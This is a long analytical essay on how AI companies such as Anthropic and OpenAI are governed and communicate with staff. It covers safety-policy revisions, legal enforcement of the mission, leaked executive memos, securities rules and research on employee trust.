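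The committee has more power over releases than Anthropic's trustees, who can stop one only through their directors. But we again need to know whether the committee uses that power. OpenAI could make this easier to judge by publishing how many releases the committee reviewed, how many it delayed and how often it asked for changes. The condition about separate directors is much easier to check, because its deadline passed in October 2026 and anyone can compare the two boards' current members.

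The attorneys general also make OpenAI's promises harder to change quietly, since amending the agreement requires their consent, though they could still give it. One critic told Fortune that OpenAI might ask them to modify the agreement if its structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, and that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants." A job candidate or investor should check whether the 2025 conditions still apply, particularly around a share sale.

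### A promise that Anthropic rewrote

A company's safety policy is much easier to change than its share structure. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out a series of safety levels. In the original wording, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advanced faster than its safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that the policy never explicitly promised a pause. Yet a longtime critic recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses sailing past the sirens.

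Those employees were relying on a policy that Anthropic could amend on its own. The 2023 version required the board to approve changes after consultation with the trust, but nobody outside the company had to agree. It also allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building more powerful AI.

A 2024 revision made the pause more explicit. Anthropic would stop training a model that reached certain dangerous capabilities until it had the required security. But under a footnote, the company might lower its safeguards if a rival passed the same threshold without equivalent ones. In that case, it would acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

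In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped the general promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic now promised to delay development if it considered itself the leader in AI and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. The new policy also separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. In return, the company offered more disclosure, including a published plan for its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models.

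Anthropic gave several reasons. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself while competitors raced ahead. The company argued that if only the careful companies stopped, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their place in safety research. It also argued that tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, and that no company could achieve some of the strongest security measures without government help.

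Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw a draft of the new policy. He welcomed the fuller reporting but worried that danger could now build up gradually without ever reaching a point that forced the company to stop. Other critics objected that the old rule was supposed to hold even when competition made it hard to keep, yet Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping it.

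Both a committed and an uncommitted company could have made this change, so the revision alone is weaker evidence than either side tends to suggest. A committed company might sincerely conclude that pausing while others continue would make the world less safe, and admitting this is better than leaving in place a promise it no longer intends to honour. The timing would be stronger evidence, because the revision would look like a way to avoid a pause if Anthropic's own tests showed that the old rule was about to force one.

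The new promise is also harder to test. Anthropic judges for itself whether it leads the industry and whether the risk is significant, and a company can nearly always point to some area where a rival is ahead. Anthropic could make the promise firmer without going back to the old one. For example, it could name an outside body to judge those two conditions, give 90 days' notice before weakening any safeguard, or require the trust's approval rather than just its advice. Until a company accepts limits like these, employees and journalists should save a dated copy of any policy they rely on.

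### Who can sue over the mission

Only shareholders, not the public, can sue to enforce a public benefit purpose, and in a listed company they must own the minimum stake set by Delaware law. The trust's single Class T share, which carries no right to profits, would fall far short of that minimum on its own. But the trust has less need to sue than other shareholders because it can replace most of the board.

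A shareholder with enough stock would still find the case hard to win. Delaware law treats directors as having met their duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. If Anthropic's directors read a report about a model's dangers, discussed it for an afternoon and released the model anyway, a court could think the decision unwise and still let it stand. The same rule protects directors who delay a model and lose billions of dollars in sales, so it allows them to follow the mission but doesn't force them to.

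Such a suit is usually a derivative action, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf. Any damages would go to the company, so a shareholder who paid heavily for lawyers might gain only a small rise in the value of their shares. Delaware courts have had very few chances to define a failure to balance.

Morley and colleagues explain that the company, and groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough, can take legal action to enforce the trust. They are the most likely to object if the trustees became strict about safety, but they could also use this power to make lazy trustees do their job.

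In OpenAI's case, the attorneys general can go to court if the Foundation neglects its charitable purpose or OpenAI breaks the 2025 conditions, and they don't need to own shares to do so. They answer to voters rather than investors, but they have limited staff and many other charities to supervise. A member of the public can send them evidence but generally cannot make them act on it.

Someone harmed by an AI model can still sue its maker under ordinary laws on negligence or defective products. They would have to prove the harm and its cause, and could not win just by showing that the company had put profit ahead of its mission.

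## Speaking openly with staff: how leaders do it and what limits them

Anthropic's employees may help decide whether the founders can overrule the trust, and they would then rely heavily on what the company's leaders had told them. Most of the leaders' talks with staff are private, which makes them harder to study than share classes. But Anthropic's chief executive has described in some detail how he speaks to staff, and leaks have let outsiders compare a few of his private remarks with his public ones.

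### Anthropic's talks and notebooks

Dario Amodei speaks to all of Anthropic for an hour every two weeks. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he brings a three- or four-page document, talks through three or four topics and then answers questions. The topics include the company's models and products, the rest of the industry and world politics. Staff call the talk a "Dario Vision Quest", or DVQ, a name he resisted because it made him sound as if he was "smoking peyote". A large fraction of the company attends, in person or by video.

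Between talks, Amodei writes in his own channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Journalists often call the longer posts essays, though he doesn't. In many of them, he answers questions from staff or responds to worries raised in internal surveys.

Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, said on a podcast in April 2026 that every employee gets a Slack "notebook" that colleagues can read. Digital Today reports that he compared the notebooks to a feed on X, where people post what they are thinking about and working on. The Mainstream's *Anthropic promotes open dissent culture, encourages employees to challenge CEO publicly* reports his account of an employee who disliked something Amodei had said at an all-hands meeting. The employee complained in Amodei's own notebook and started a big debate.

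This is one executive's anecdote, and it doesn't tell us whether Amodei changed his mind. But it is more useful than a general assurance that everyone can speak freely, because colleagues who saw the debate could contradict the executive's account. Arguing in public also suits some people better than others. In *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*, Quiroz-Gutierrez compares Amodei's bluntness with the investor Ray Dalio's "radical transparency", which some critics think could make employees more closed off.

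Amodei estimates that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on Anthropic's culture, a figure outsiders cannot check. In a 50-hour week, 40% would be 20 hours. The talks average only half an hour a week, so most of that time must go on other things, such as writing and dealing with colleagues. He can spend so much time on culture partly because he manages only one person, his chief of staff (Fore, 2026, *Dario Amodei has only 1 direct report, his chief of staff*). The other senior leaders report to Daniela Amodei. A chief executive with the usual ten or so direct reports would find this hard to copy.

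### Why Amodei does it

Amodei speaks directly to all staff mainly because of Anthropic's size. He told Patel that with 2,500 people he could no longer explain the company's strategy and values person by person, and that speaking to everyone directly has value that is hard to get when a message goes "down the chain six levels deep". He also wants "a reputation of telling the company the truth about what's happening". He thinks public statements often have to be defensive because so many people interpret them in bad faith, but with colleagues he trusts, he can avoid "corpo speak" and be "entirely unfiltered". He believes this openness makes Anthropic a better place to work and more likely to achieve its mission.

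Staff hear from him about 26 times a year and can compare some of what he tells them with their own work, so he would find it harder to mislead them than the public. But a company with no interest in safety would also want its staff to work together, so the talks are weak evidence of a commitment to safety.

The talks might make staff less critical. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article that found Amodei's talks and writing had made some beliefs seem obvious inside the company, such as the belief that AI will inevitably supersede humans. A former employee told the Post that colleagues thought "it's responsible to acquire more power" because Anthropic would use it responsibly. An employee who had heard the case for that view every two weeks for years might struggle to judge it.

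### How to do it, and how it turns into ceremony

A leader who wants staff to be able to check what they hear can follow six steps:

1. Write the argument out before speaking. Full sentences expose gaps that slides can hide, and staff can reread them later. This has become ceremony when the communications department writes the text, or when it never includes a good argument against the decision.
2. Speak on a fixed schedule. Staff then don't take every meeting as a sign of crisis, and leaders can't easily avoid them in a bad week. It's a poor sign if leaders cancel meetings just after something has gone wrong.
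3. Take questions that nobody has screened. This lets staff raise subjects their leaders would rather avoid. In a large company somebody has to choose the questions, so it's best to let staff vote and to publish the whole list, including the ones that nobody answered. Watch for long answers that use up the time, or a moderator who merges three pointed questions into a mild one.
4. Record important decisions with the reasons for them. The record should name the person who decided, the options they rejected and what would change their mind. It prevents leaders from inventing a better reason afterwards. If it contains only decisions that worked out well, somebody is probably editing it.
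5. Report later what changed. Staff stop raising problems if they never hear what happened to the last one. A leader might go through the questions from two months earlier and tell staff which led to a change, which didn't and why. The step has become ceremony when all the changes are about lunch and parking.
6. Tell staff what you are withholding and why. They can then distinguish a secret from an oversight, and ask again once the reason no longer applies. Be suspicious if "legal reasons" covers everything and nothing ever comes out.

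A short announcement can cover several of these steps. Here is one from an imaginary company:

> We've postponed the model we planned to launch on 3 June. Two safety tests disagreed, and Maria, who runs testing, decided to repeat them. The sales team wanted to launch with tighter limits, and I thought they had a good case. I can't tell you which customer is affected, because our contract forbids it. I'll tell you on 1 July what the tests found, or why I still can't.

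An employee who hears this knows whom to ask and when to expect an answer. If 1 July passes without one, everybody will notice.

Anthropic follows at least some of these steps. Amodei writes a text, keeps to a schedule and takes questions, but he didn't tell Patel who chooses the questions or whether he reports back on them. A job candidate could ask an interviewer which decision last changed because an employee objected.

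### Google's and OpenAI's meetings

For most of its history, Google held a weekly all-hands meeting called TGIF, where its founders took questions that staff had submitted and voted on. Executives discussed unreleased products in front of thousands of people, and for years very little leaked.

That changed as staff and management fell out. In 2018 employees protested against Google's work for the Pentagon, its plans for a censored search engine in China, and large payouts to executives accused of sexual harassment. At one meeting about the search engine, someone passed the executives' remarks to a reporter, who posted them online before the meeting ended.

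In November 2019 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cut the meetings to once a month, limited them to products and business strategy, and moved workplace issues to separate sessions. He blamed a "coordinated effort" to share the conversations outside the company, and added that only about a quarter of employees watched in a typical week, down from 80% a decade earlier. Some employees suspected that he also wanted to avoid difficult questions. Both explanations may be right. Employees who lose an argument inside a company have more reason to take it to a reporter, and management may respond to the leaks by restricting discussion further.

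OpenAI's leaders also use all-hands meetings and Slack memos, and much of what they tell staff reaches the press quickly. Friar's remarks about listing in 2027 and Altman's about slowing down are recent examples. In July 2025, after Meta hired several OpenAI researchers, Altman told their colleagues that "missionaries will beat mercenaries." That December he declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT as Google caught up.

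Outsiders know about OpenAI's memos mainly because someone leaked the newsworthy ones, and about Anthropic's talks largely because Amodei has described them himself. Neither is a random sample, so it would be unfair to conclude that OpenAI's leaders talk mostly about competition and Anthropic's mostly about humanity.

OpenAI is also the clearest example of a company withholding reasons without explaining why. When its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors but gave staff no examples. At an all-hands meeting that day, employees asked Sutskever, a board member, whether this was a coup. He replied that they could call it that, though he disagreed. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. They had other motives too, since a share sale that would have made many of them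 rich was at risk. The board may have had good legal reasons for its silence, but it didn't explain those either, which made it easy for staff to assume the worst.

xAI tried something different in February 2026, when it posted a 45-minute recording of an all-hands meeting on X. Publishing a meeting lets the public hear what the staff hear. If leaders plan to publish it from the start, though, they will probably be about as frank as at a press conference.

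### Growth and secrecy

Anthropic grew from 2,300 employees at the end of 2025 to about 3,500 by October 2026, according to Fore and Quiroz-Gutierrez. So at least a third of its staff had joined that year.

As a company grows, each employee gets fewer chances to ask questions. Suppose leaders answer ten questions at each of 26 talks a year, or 260 in total. In a company of 250 people, everyone could ask about one a year. With 3,500 people, each would wait more than 13 years to ask one, and with 5,000, about 19. Written channels help, but nobody can read thousands of notebooks, so most employees will see only the posts that colleagues share.

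Growth also weakens the trust that Amodei's openness depends on. He told Patel that he can be unfiltered because Anthropic tries to hire people it trusts. Landymore (2026) reported that by August 2026 he was worried that new hires had not come for the mission, in an article whose headline, *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, is much harsher than the worry it describes. Someone who joined for the pay may do excellent work and keep every secret, but a leader who is no longer sure why people joined will probably tell them less.

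Some secrecy is deliberate. Amodei was already cautious at OpenAI, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information. While OpenAI was still encouraging staff to share research publicly, he pushed for reviews of whether publishing it could be dangerous, and made much of his team's code and many of its Slack channels private. He wrote memos on a computer cut off from all networks and handed out printed copies. In a 2023 interview, he said only a few people at Anthropic knew about certain research advances, because each extra person who knows makes a leak more likely.

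An employee may therefore know what Amodei thinks about China but not how another team made training cheaper. This secrecy is reasonable, since a rival or a foreign government would pay a lot for the method. It becomes a safety problem when the people who assess a model can't find out how capable it is. Employees should ask who can see the results of tests for dangerous abilities, because an open notebook culture doesn't guarantee access to them.

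### What leaks have let outsiders compare

The risk of a leak rises with the size of the audience. If each listener has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing a talk to a reporter, the chance that at least one does is about 2.5% with 250 listeners and 30% with 3,500. Anthropic's staff have been much more discreet than this example assumes. Heath (2026), in *Dario's big leak*, found only two of Amodei's messages to staff that had leaked by March 2026.

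Amodei wrote the first message in July 2025, telling staff that Anthropic would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments* quotes it at length. Amodei admitted that taking the money would probably enrich "dictators" and that he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier of AI would be much harder without it.

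The Decoder compared the message with his earlier public argument that democracies must "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world". The two are in tension, and he expected critics to call him a hypocrite. He answered that a company can campaign for a ban on something for everyone and still, reluctantly, do it if the ban fails. Anthropic later gave similar reasoning for dropping its general promise to pause.

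Outsiders can learn just as much by comparing the message to staff with Anthropic's official comment. A spokesperson told WIRED that the company believed in sharing the benefits of AI and served the Middle East commercially. The message to staff was far franker about the drawbacks, including the danger that investors would gain "soft power" over Anthropic by holding out the prospect of more money later. This difference supports Amodei's claim that he is more open with staff than with the public, but it also shows how much the public version left out.

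Outsiders can check whether Anthropic followed the plan in the message. Amodei wanted purely financial investments, and said Anthropic would "hold firm" if investors asked for more, such as large data centres in the Gulf. The company has since named state-backed funds from Qatar and Abu Dhabi among its investors, so it did accept Gulf money. To check whether it held firm, outsiders would need to look at where it trains its models and what it has agreed with those funds.

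The second leak did far more damage. In late February 2026, Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed because the company refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI quickly made its own deal. Within hours, Amodei wrote a memo to staff calling OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and Altman's public statements "straight up lies" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*). He also accused Altman of "dictator-style praise to Trump".

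The memo leaked the following week. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job* that the White House had been looking for a way to calm the dispute, and that the leak encouraged officials to carry out their threat to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Albergotti thought the memo was unnecessary because employees already knew Amodei's views from his public protest.

Amodei apologised for the memo's tone. He told the public that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views", and that Anthropic and the Pentagon had much more in common than they had differences. To his credit, his position on the two forbidden uses was the same in the memo and in public. But the apology makes his other messages to staff harder to interpret, because if he writes some of them in anger, "unfiltered" doesn't always mean "what he really thinks". Waiting a day before posting might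 have made the memo more accurate as well as more polite.

In a passage quoted by Futurism, Amodei contrasted Anthropic's integrity with safety theatre "for the benefit of employees". That is a fair concern about OpenAI, but Anthropic's staff could also ask whether a memo that praised their own company's integrity was theatre for their benefit.

In an older memo that became public through court records, Amodei told staff in 2022 that he saw a 20 to 30 percent chance that AGI would destroy humanity or permanently stunt it, as Slashdot quotes the Post. 凤凰网 reports that he has since publicly put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25 percent. Anthropic was a small private company when he wrote the memo, and he had little reason to expect a court to publish it. The similarity between his private and public estimates is therefore good evidence that he believes what he tells the public about the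 danger, though someone can sincerely fear a technology and still build it too fast.

### What a share listing changes

Companies often cite securities law when they stop telling staff things. Three sets of US rules matter here, and they apply to different people.

| Rules | Who must follow them | When they apply | Effect on talks with staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on promoting a share offering | The company, its banks and anyone speaking for them | From planning the offering until shortly after trading starts | A memo that talks up the shares may count as an illegal offer |
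| Insider trading | Anyone who trades or passes on information in breach of a duty of confidence, including ordinary staff | Always, even at a private company | Staff who hear important unpublished news may have to stop trading |
| Selective disclosure (Regulation FD) | Listed US companies, their senior officials and staff who regularly deal with investors | After listing | None directly, because staff are not outsiders |

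The limits on promotion exist so that investors rely on the prospectus instead of publicity. Before a company publicly files its prospectus, it can announce the planned offering with only basic details and gauge large investors' interest, but it generally can't offer shares to anyone else. After filing, most written offers must take the form of a prospectus. The SEC interprets "offer" broadly, so enthusiastic remarks about a company's future can count even if they don't mention shares. If a company breaks the rules, the SEC can delay the sale, and buyers may be able to demand their money back for up to a year.

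In 2004, Playboy published an interview with Google's founders just before the company went public. Google had to add the whole interview to its prospectus and warn investors that it might have to buy back shares. Messages to staff can cause similar trouble. In August 2011, while the discount company Groupon was preparing to go public, its chief executive sent employees a long memo defending its prospects. The memo leaked the same day, and newspapers reported that the SEC had raised concerns about it. Groupon postponed its presentations to investors, though falling markets were also a reason.

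These limits already apply to OpenAI, although it is still private. Its lawyers would have had reason to worry about the revenue slides Friar showed staff in August. The limits on Anthropic should ease in mid-December 2026, because dealers must provide a prospectus to buyers for 25 days after a new listing, and companies usually stay cautious for that long.

Insider-trading rules apply for much longer. Suppose an Anthropic employee hears at an all-hands that the next model will be six months late. She sells 1,000 shares at $97, and the price falls to $80 when the public finds out, so she has avoided a $17,000 loss. A court can make her give up the $17,000 and pay a penalty of up to three times that amount, or $51,000, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. If she tips off a friend in return for some benefit, both can be liable.

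The rules can also cover other companies' shares. An OpenAI employee who learns of a huge unannounced chip order and buys the supplier's stock may be breaking the law, even though OpenAI has no public shares.

Employees can protect themselves by setting up a trading plan while they have no inside information. Ordinary staff must then wait at least 30 days before the first trade, and directors and senior executives at least 90. Companies usually also ban trading in the weeks before they publish results. If Amodei told all 3,500 employees about an unpublished fall in revenue, Anthropic might have to stop every one of them from selling shares until the news was public. Telling only 50 people is simpler, so staff at a newly listed company will probably hear fewer figures.

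Regulation FD, short for "fair disclosure", stops a listed company from giving important news to people likely to trade on it, such as fund managers, brokers and shareholders, before it tells the public. The SEC has confirmed that a company may tell its own employees confidential information, even if they own shares. An employee who leaks a talk without permission is not speaking for the company, so the leak does not break this rule. But if an Anthropic director deliberately repeated part of a DVQ to a fund manager who had not agreed to keep it secret, the company would have to publish the information at the same time. If the disclosure was accidental, the company would have 24 hours or until the start of the next day's trading, whichever came later.

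None of these rules forbids a leader from telling staff that a safety test went badly or that two executives disagree about a launch. But when a few models bring in most of the revenue, such news can move the share price, so lawyers will want to limit who hears it. A company can often solve this by telling the public at the same time, while leaving out any details that would help an attacker.

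## Judging whether staff trust is well founded

Employees who hear from their chief executive every two weeks usually form an opinion about whether to believe what they hear. Journalists and job candidates ask for that opinion and treat it as inside information. It is useful, but an employee can sincerely trust an untrustworthy leader, and a thousand colleagues who agree may all be relying on the same talks.

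### Trust and trustworthiness

Leaders are trustworthy on some matter if they tell the truth about it and do what they promised, whether or not staff trust them. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, argues that greater openness need not lead people to trust the right leaders. Publishing more information ends secrecy, but it doesn't stop anyone from lying. It can even make people less honest, because people who know their words will become public "may massage the truth".

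In her view, it helps to be able to trace a claim to a particular person and run some checks on it. A talk with live questions helps with tracing, since staff know who made the claim and can ask about it. Checking the claim is harder. Staff can compare some of what Amodei says with their own work, but not what he says about Anthropic's talks with investors.

O'Neill also doubts that surveys reveal much about trust. Many people tell pollsters that they distrust companies whose products they keep using. Those who really distrust tap water boil it or buy bottled water, so where people have a choice, their actions are better evidence than their words. AI researchers have plenty of choice about where to work. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80% of its recruits for at least two years, against 67% at OpenAI. But Anthropic's shares were rising fast, which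 gave people a good reason to stay even if they didn't trust the company.

People also trust each other on some matters and not others, as a patient might trust a family doctor with a sore throat but not with heart surgery. An Anthropic employee might reasonably believe Amodei about how dangerous AI is and doubt him about whether the company could afford a long pause. In an interview, it's therefore better to ask about one statement and how the employee knows it was true than to ask, "Do you trust the leadership?"

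### Openness as staff perceive it

In 2016 the management scholars Schnackenberg and Tomlinson brought together earlier research and divided transparency into disclosure (people get the information they need), clarity (they can understand it) and accuracy (it is correct). A slide that shows fast-growing revenue but omits the losses can be clear and accurate, but it falls short on disclosure. A prospectus with 94 pages of risk warnings discloses the risks but is hard to understand.

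Tomlinson and Schnackenberg (2022) later tested the idea on employees in *The effects of transparency perceptions on trustworthiness perceptions and trust*, asking one group about their direct manager and another about their company's top managers. Disclosure, clarity and accuracy affected trust in different ways, by changing how able, well-meaning and honest the managers seemed. A manager who shares accurate information that nobody can follow may therefore gain little trust from it. Related research, summarised in Case Western Reserve University's *The dimensional structure of transparency*, also found that people's ratings of information predicted how trustworthy they found its source.

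All these results concern perceptions, since employees rated whether the information *seemed* accurate and nobody compared it with the facts. *Organizational responses to transparency determinants* (Král and Schnackenberg, 2024) gives the example of Bernard Madoff's investment firm, which sent its clients plenty of information that misrepresented its results. Until the fraud came out in 2008, many of those clients would probably have rated the firm highly for disclosure, clarity and accuracy. A similar survey at an AI company could help its leaders find out why staff don't believe them, but it couldn't show whether staff should believe them.

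### What happened when workers had more privacy

Experiments can show how openness affects people's work as well as their opinions. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a Chinese mobile phone factory with 14,000 workers, where managers could see every production line. He placed students there as ordinary workers, and they found that their colleagues hid useful shortcuts whenever a manager came near, because explaining a shortcut took longer than using it.

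Bernstein had planned to test the effect of making work more visible. Then a worker remarked that her line would be much more productive behind a curtain, so he tested that instead. He put curtains around two randomly chosen lines, each with a day and a night shift, and compared them with 28 other line-shifts for five months.

| Defect-free devices per hour | Before the curtains | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
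| Lines behind curtains | 216 | 240 |
| Other lines | 219 | 218 |

Output behind the curtains rose by about 11%, or closer to 7% in estimates that adjust for differences between individual lines, and two lines is a small sample. Still, the workers probably didn't speed up just because they felt watched by researchers, because the night shift thought the curtains were there for the day shift and improved too. Workers said they could now fix small problems at once and try ideas before having to justify them.

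Bernstein studied managers watching workers, whereas Anthropic's staff talks are meant to tell workers what managers think, so his result doesn't count against the talks. It is more relevant to Anthropic's open notebooks. A researcher with a half-formed worry about a safety test may want to discuss it with four colleagues before thousands can read it. But privacy was less risky in the factory, which could check its finished devices for defects. AI companies have no equally reliable final check, so if a team privately took a shortcut in safety testing, others might not notice until after the release.

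*The Performance Effects of Giving Front-Line Employees Direct Access to Performance Data* (Bernstein and Li, 2026) describes a later experiment at a US gas utility whose supervisors received daily figures on how mechanics spent their time. Mechanics in four work centres could see their own and their teammates' figures, while those in seven others could not. In those four centres, time the company classed as nonproductive fell by 11% relative to the others, but productive time barely changed. One participant said the figures led people to "conform, not excel". If an AI company published every team's count of failed safety tests, some teams might likewise try not to stand out, perhaps by running fewer tests.

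The effect was larger among mechanics who found their supervisors unsupportive. That is a reason to give AI staff the test results themselves rather than only a manager's summary, particularly when they doubt the manager.

### Showing staff the company's finances

The strongest evidence on sharing financial information comes from a German supermarket chain. In *Information Provision, Incentives, and Attention*, Manthei, Sliwka and Vogelsang (2021) randomly assigned 363 store managers to four groups for three months. One group received the profit margins of individual products, a short online training course and a monthly profit report. Another received a bonus linked to profit, a third received both the information and the bonus, and the control group received neither.

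Giving managers information without a bonus raised profits, and in nearly all the comparisons it raised them by more than the bonus did. Managers used the information to give high-margin products better places in their stores. An AI researcher who learns last quarter's revenue has no similarly direct way to use it to raise profits, so a similar gain is unlikely. The experiment also measured profit rather than trust.

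A smaller finding of the study matters more for a company with a mission, because managers in all three treatment groups reported aiming more strongly to raise profits than the control group did. Manthei and colleagues argue that both the information and the bonus drew attention to profit. If an AI company's leaders show revenue at every all-hands meeting but safety results only once a year, they may lead staff to care more about revenue than safety, even if the figures are honest.

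Research on how financial openness makes staff feel is weaker. The Ladders, a careers website, describes a study which found that workers whose employers shared financial information were less stressed. The link held regardless of hours, position, education, gender or race. But companies that share their accounts may be better run or have better news, either of which could explain the lower stress. Staff can also feel calm because a leader has wrongly reassured them.

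### Leaders who admit they have an interest

A chief executive might tell staff, "I own a lot of shares, so bear that in mind when I argue for growth." This is honest, but an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005 suggests that listeners don't take such disclosures into account nearly enough.

Participants guessed how much money was in a jar of coins they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar more closely sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the participant's guess was accurate, and others when it was high. The researchers told some participants how their advisers were paid.

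| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate guesses | about $16 | about $14 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| High guesses, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate more. They may have expected participants to discount the advice, or felt freer to mislead people who had been warned. Participants did discount the advice, but not enough, so they earned less than those who didn't know about the conflict.

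An AI company's leader should exaggerate less than the advisers in the study did, because the advisers were strangers with no reputation to protect and the leader has to face the same staff again in two weeks. Staff may also be able to consult someone who doesn't share the leader's interest, which the participants could not do. Without such a person, an employee who hears "I'm biased, but" still has to work out how much to discount what the leader says.

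### OpenAI's staff and its board

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Altman for not being "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as the board's chair, and he resigned in protest. On Monday, Microsoft offered to hire both men and any colleagues who wanted to follow. In their letter, OpenAI's employees threatened to accept the offer unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. On Tuesday night, OpenAI announced a deal for him to return with a mostly new board.

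The letter showed that nearly all the staff preferred Altman to the directors, who could not run the company without them. It was much weaker evidence about whether he had misled the board. Most employees had never attended a board meeting, and the staff had seen no evidence for the accusation when they signed. They complained in the letter that the directors had provided no written evidence.

Two of the letter's signers, Sutskever and then chief technology officer Mira Murati, knew far more. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal, and had earlier sent other directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He testified in a lawsuit in 2025 that much of its material came from Murati. After the dismissal, Sutskever publicly regretted his part in it and said he wanted to reunite the company. A signature therefore didn't necessarily mean that the signer believed Altman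 had been candid. The memo isn't conclusive either, since Sutskever had not checked all of Murati's account with the people involved.

The planned share sale also gave employees a reason to sign, since its price valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier that year. Shares worth $1 million at the old price would fetch about $3 million in the sale, but might be worth very little if everyone left for Microsoft. An employee who fully believed the board's complaint could still have signed to save the sale. Business Insider later reported that some staff had felt pressure from colleagues to sign and did not want to work for Microsoft. Many also liked Altman, or feared that the company's collapse would damage its mission.

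The likelihood ratio gives a rough idea of how little the letter proves. If such a letter had a 90% chance of appearing when the complaint was unfounded and a 75% chance when it was justified, the ratio would be 1.2. Someone who was 50% confident that the complaint was unfounded should then become only about 55% confident.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents, interviewed dozens of people and reported in March 2024. OpenAI published only a summary. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

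That conclusion concerns whether the board had to dismiss him, not whether he had been candid. Trust could have broken down because he misled the directors or because they misjudged him. Two months later Helen Toner, a director who had voted him out, finally gave public examples of his alleged lack of candor. She said the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about safety processes. OpenAI has said that his ownership of the fund was temporary and that he had no financial interest in it.

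The new chair, Bret Taylor, responded to Toner by citing the review and pointing out that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. The percentage was accurate, but it wasn't evidence of whether the board had known about the fund. That would have to be checked in old emails and minutes.

### Who joins, who stays and what they hear

OpenAI's staff in 2023 were also an unrepresentative group. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that, according to former employees, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders neglected safety and were not trustworthy enough. So some of the people most likely to agree with the board's complaint had left almost three years before the letter circulated.

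Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. People who already thought a careful company should build powerful AI were more likely to apply.

A made-up example shows how much hiring and departures can affect staff trust. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 qualified researchers trust a company's leaders. The company recruits 60% of those who trust them and 5% of the rest, or 120 believers and 40 doubters. In its first staff survey, 75% trust the leaders, compared with 20% of the field. If half the doubters and a tenth of the believers leave during the next year, trust rises to 84%, even though nobody has changed their mind and the leaders have done nothing to earn the increase.

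The remedy is to follow the same people over time. It would be equally informative if many of the 40 doubters came to trust the leaders after seeing them at work, or if believers lost their trust despite starting out inclined to give the company the benefit of the doubt. Outsiders can do some of this when a recruit has left a written record. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explained his plans to join the company after years of publishing research on how AI could cause a catastrophe. Anyone can compare what he writes now with what he wrote before he had Anthropic colleagues or shares. He disclosed that he had shown the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, but stressed that he spoke only for himself.

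People can also talk themselves into trusting their employer. An employee with $3 million in shares would find it expensive and upsetting to conclude that the company was reckless. Most of the arguments she hears come from her leaders, who know more than she does and have spent years making their case. If she can't find a flaw in their arguments, they may be sound, or the people around her may have no reason to point one out.

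### Vendrov's memories of Anthropic

In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes this experience from his time in a junior role there, from late 2022 to May 2023, when the company was still small. Within weeks he had doubts. He had expected to help decide how Anthropic would put its models to beneficial use, but found that others had already made most of the decisions and that the company was pursuing customer-service work to raise revenue. He also couldn't see how its research would keep much more powerful AI safe. By December, he felt the company wasn't doing what mattered but, in his words, "I can't win any of the arguments". He concluded that he needed to work harder and find better arguments.

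Losing an argument to a more experienced speaker is weak evidence that an employee is wrong, particularly if the speaker also has more information. An employee who loses every argument may still be wrong, and Vendrov allowed for this at the time because he knew he liked his own grand theories too much. He could have asked the leaders what result would make them change course, which doesn't require winning a debate.

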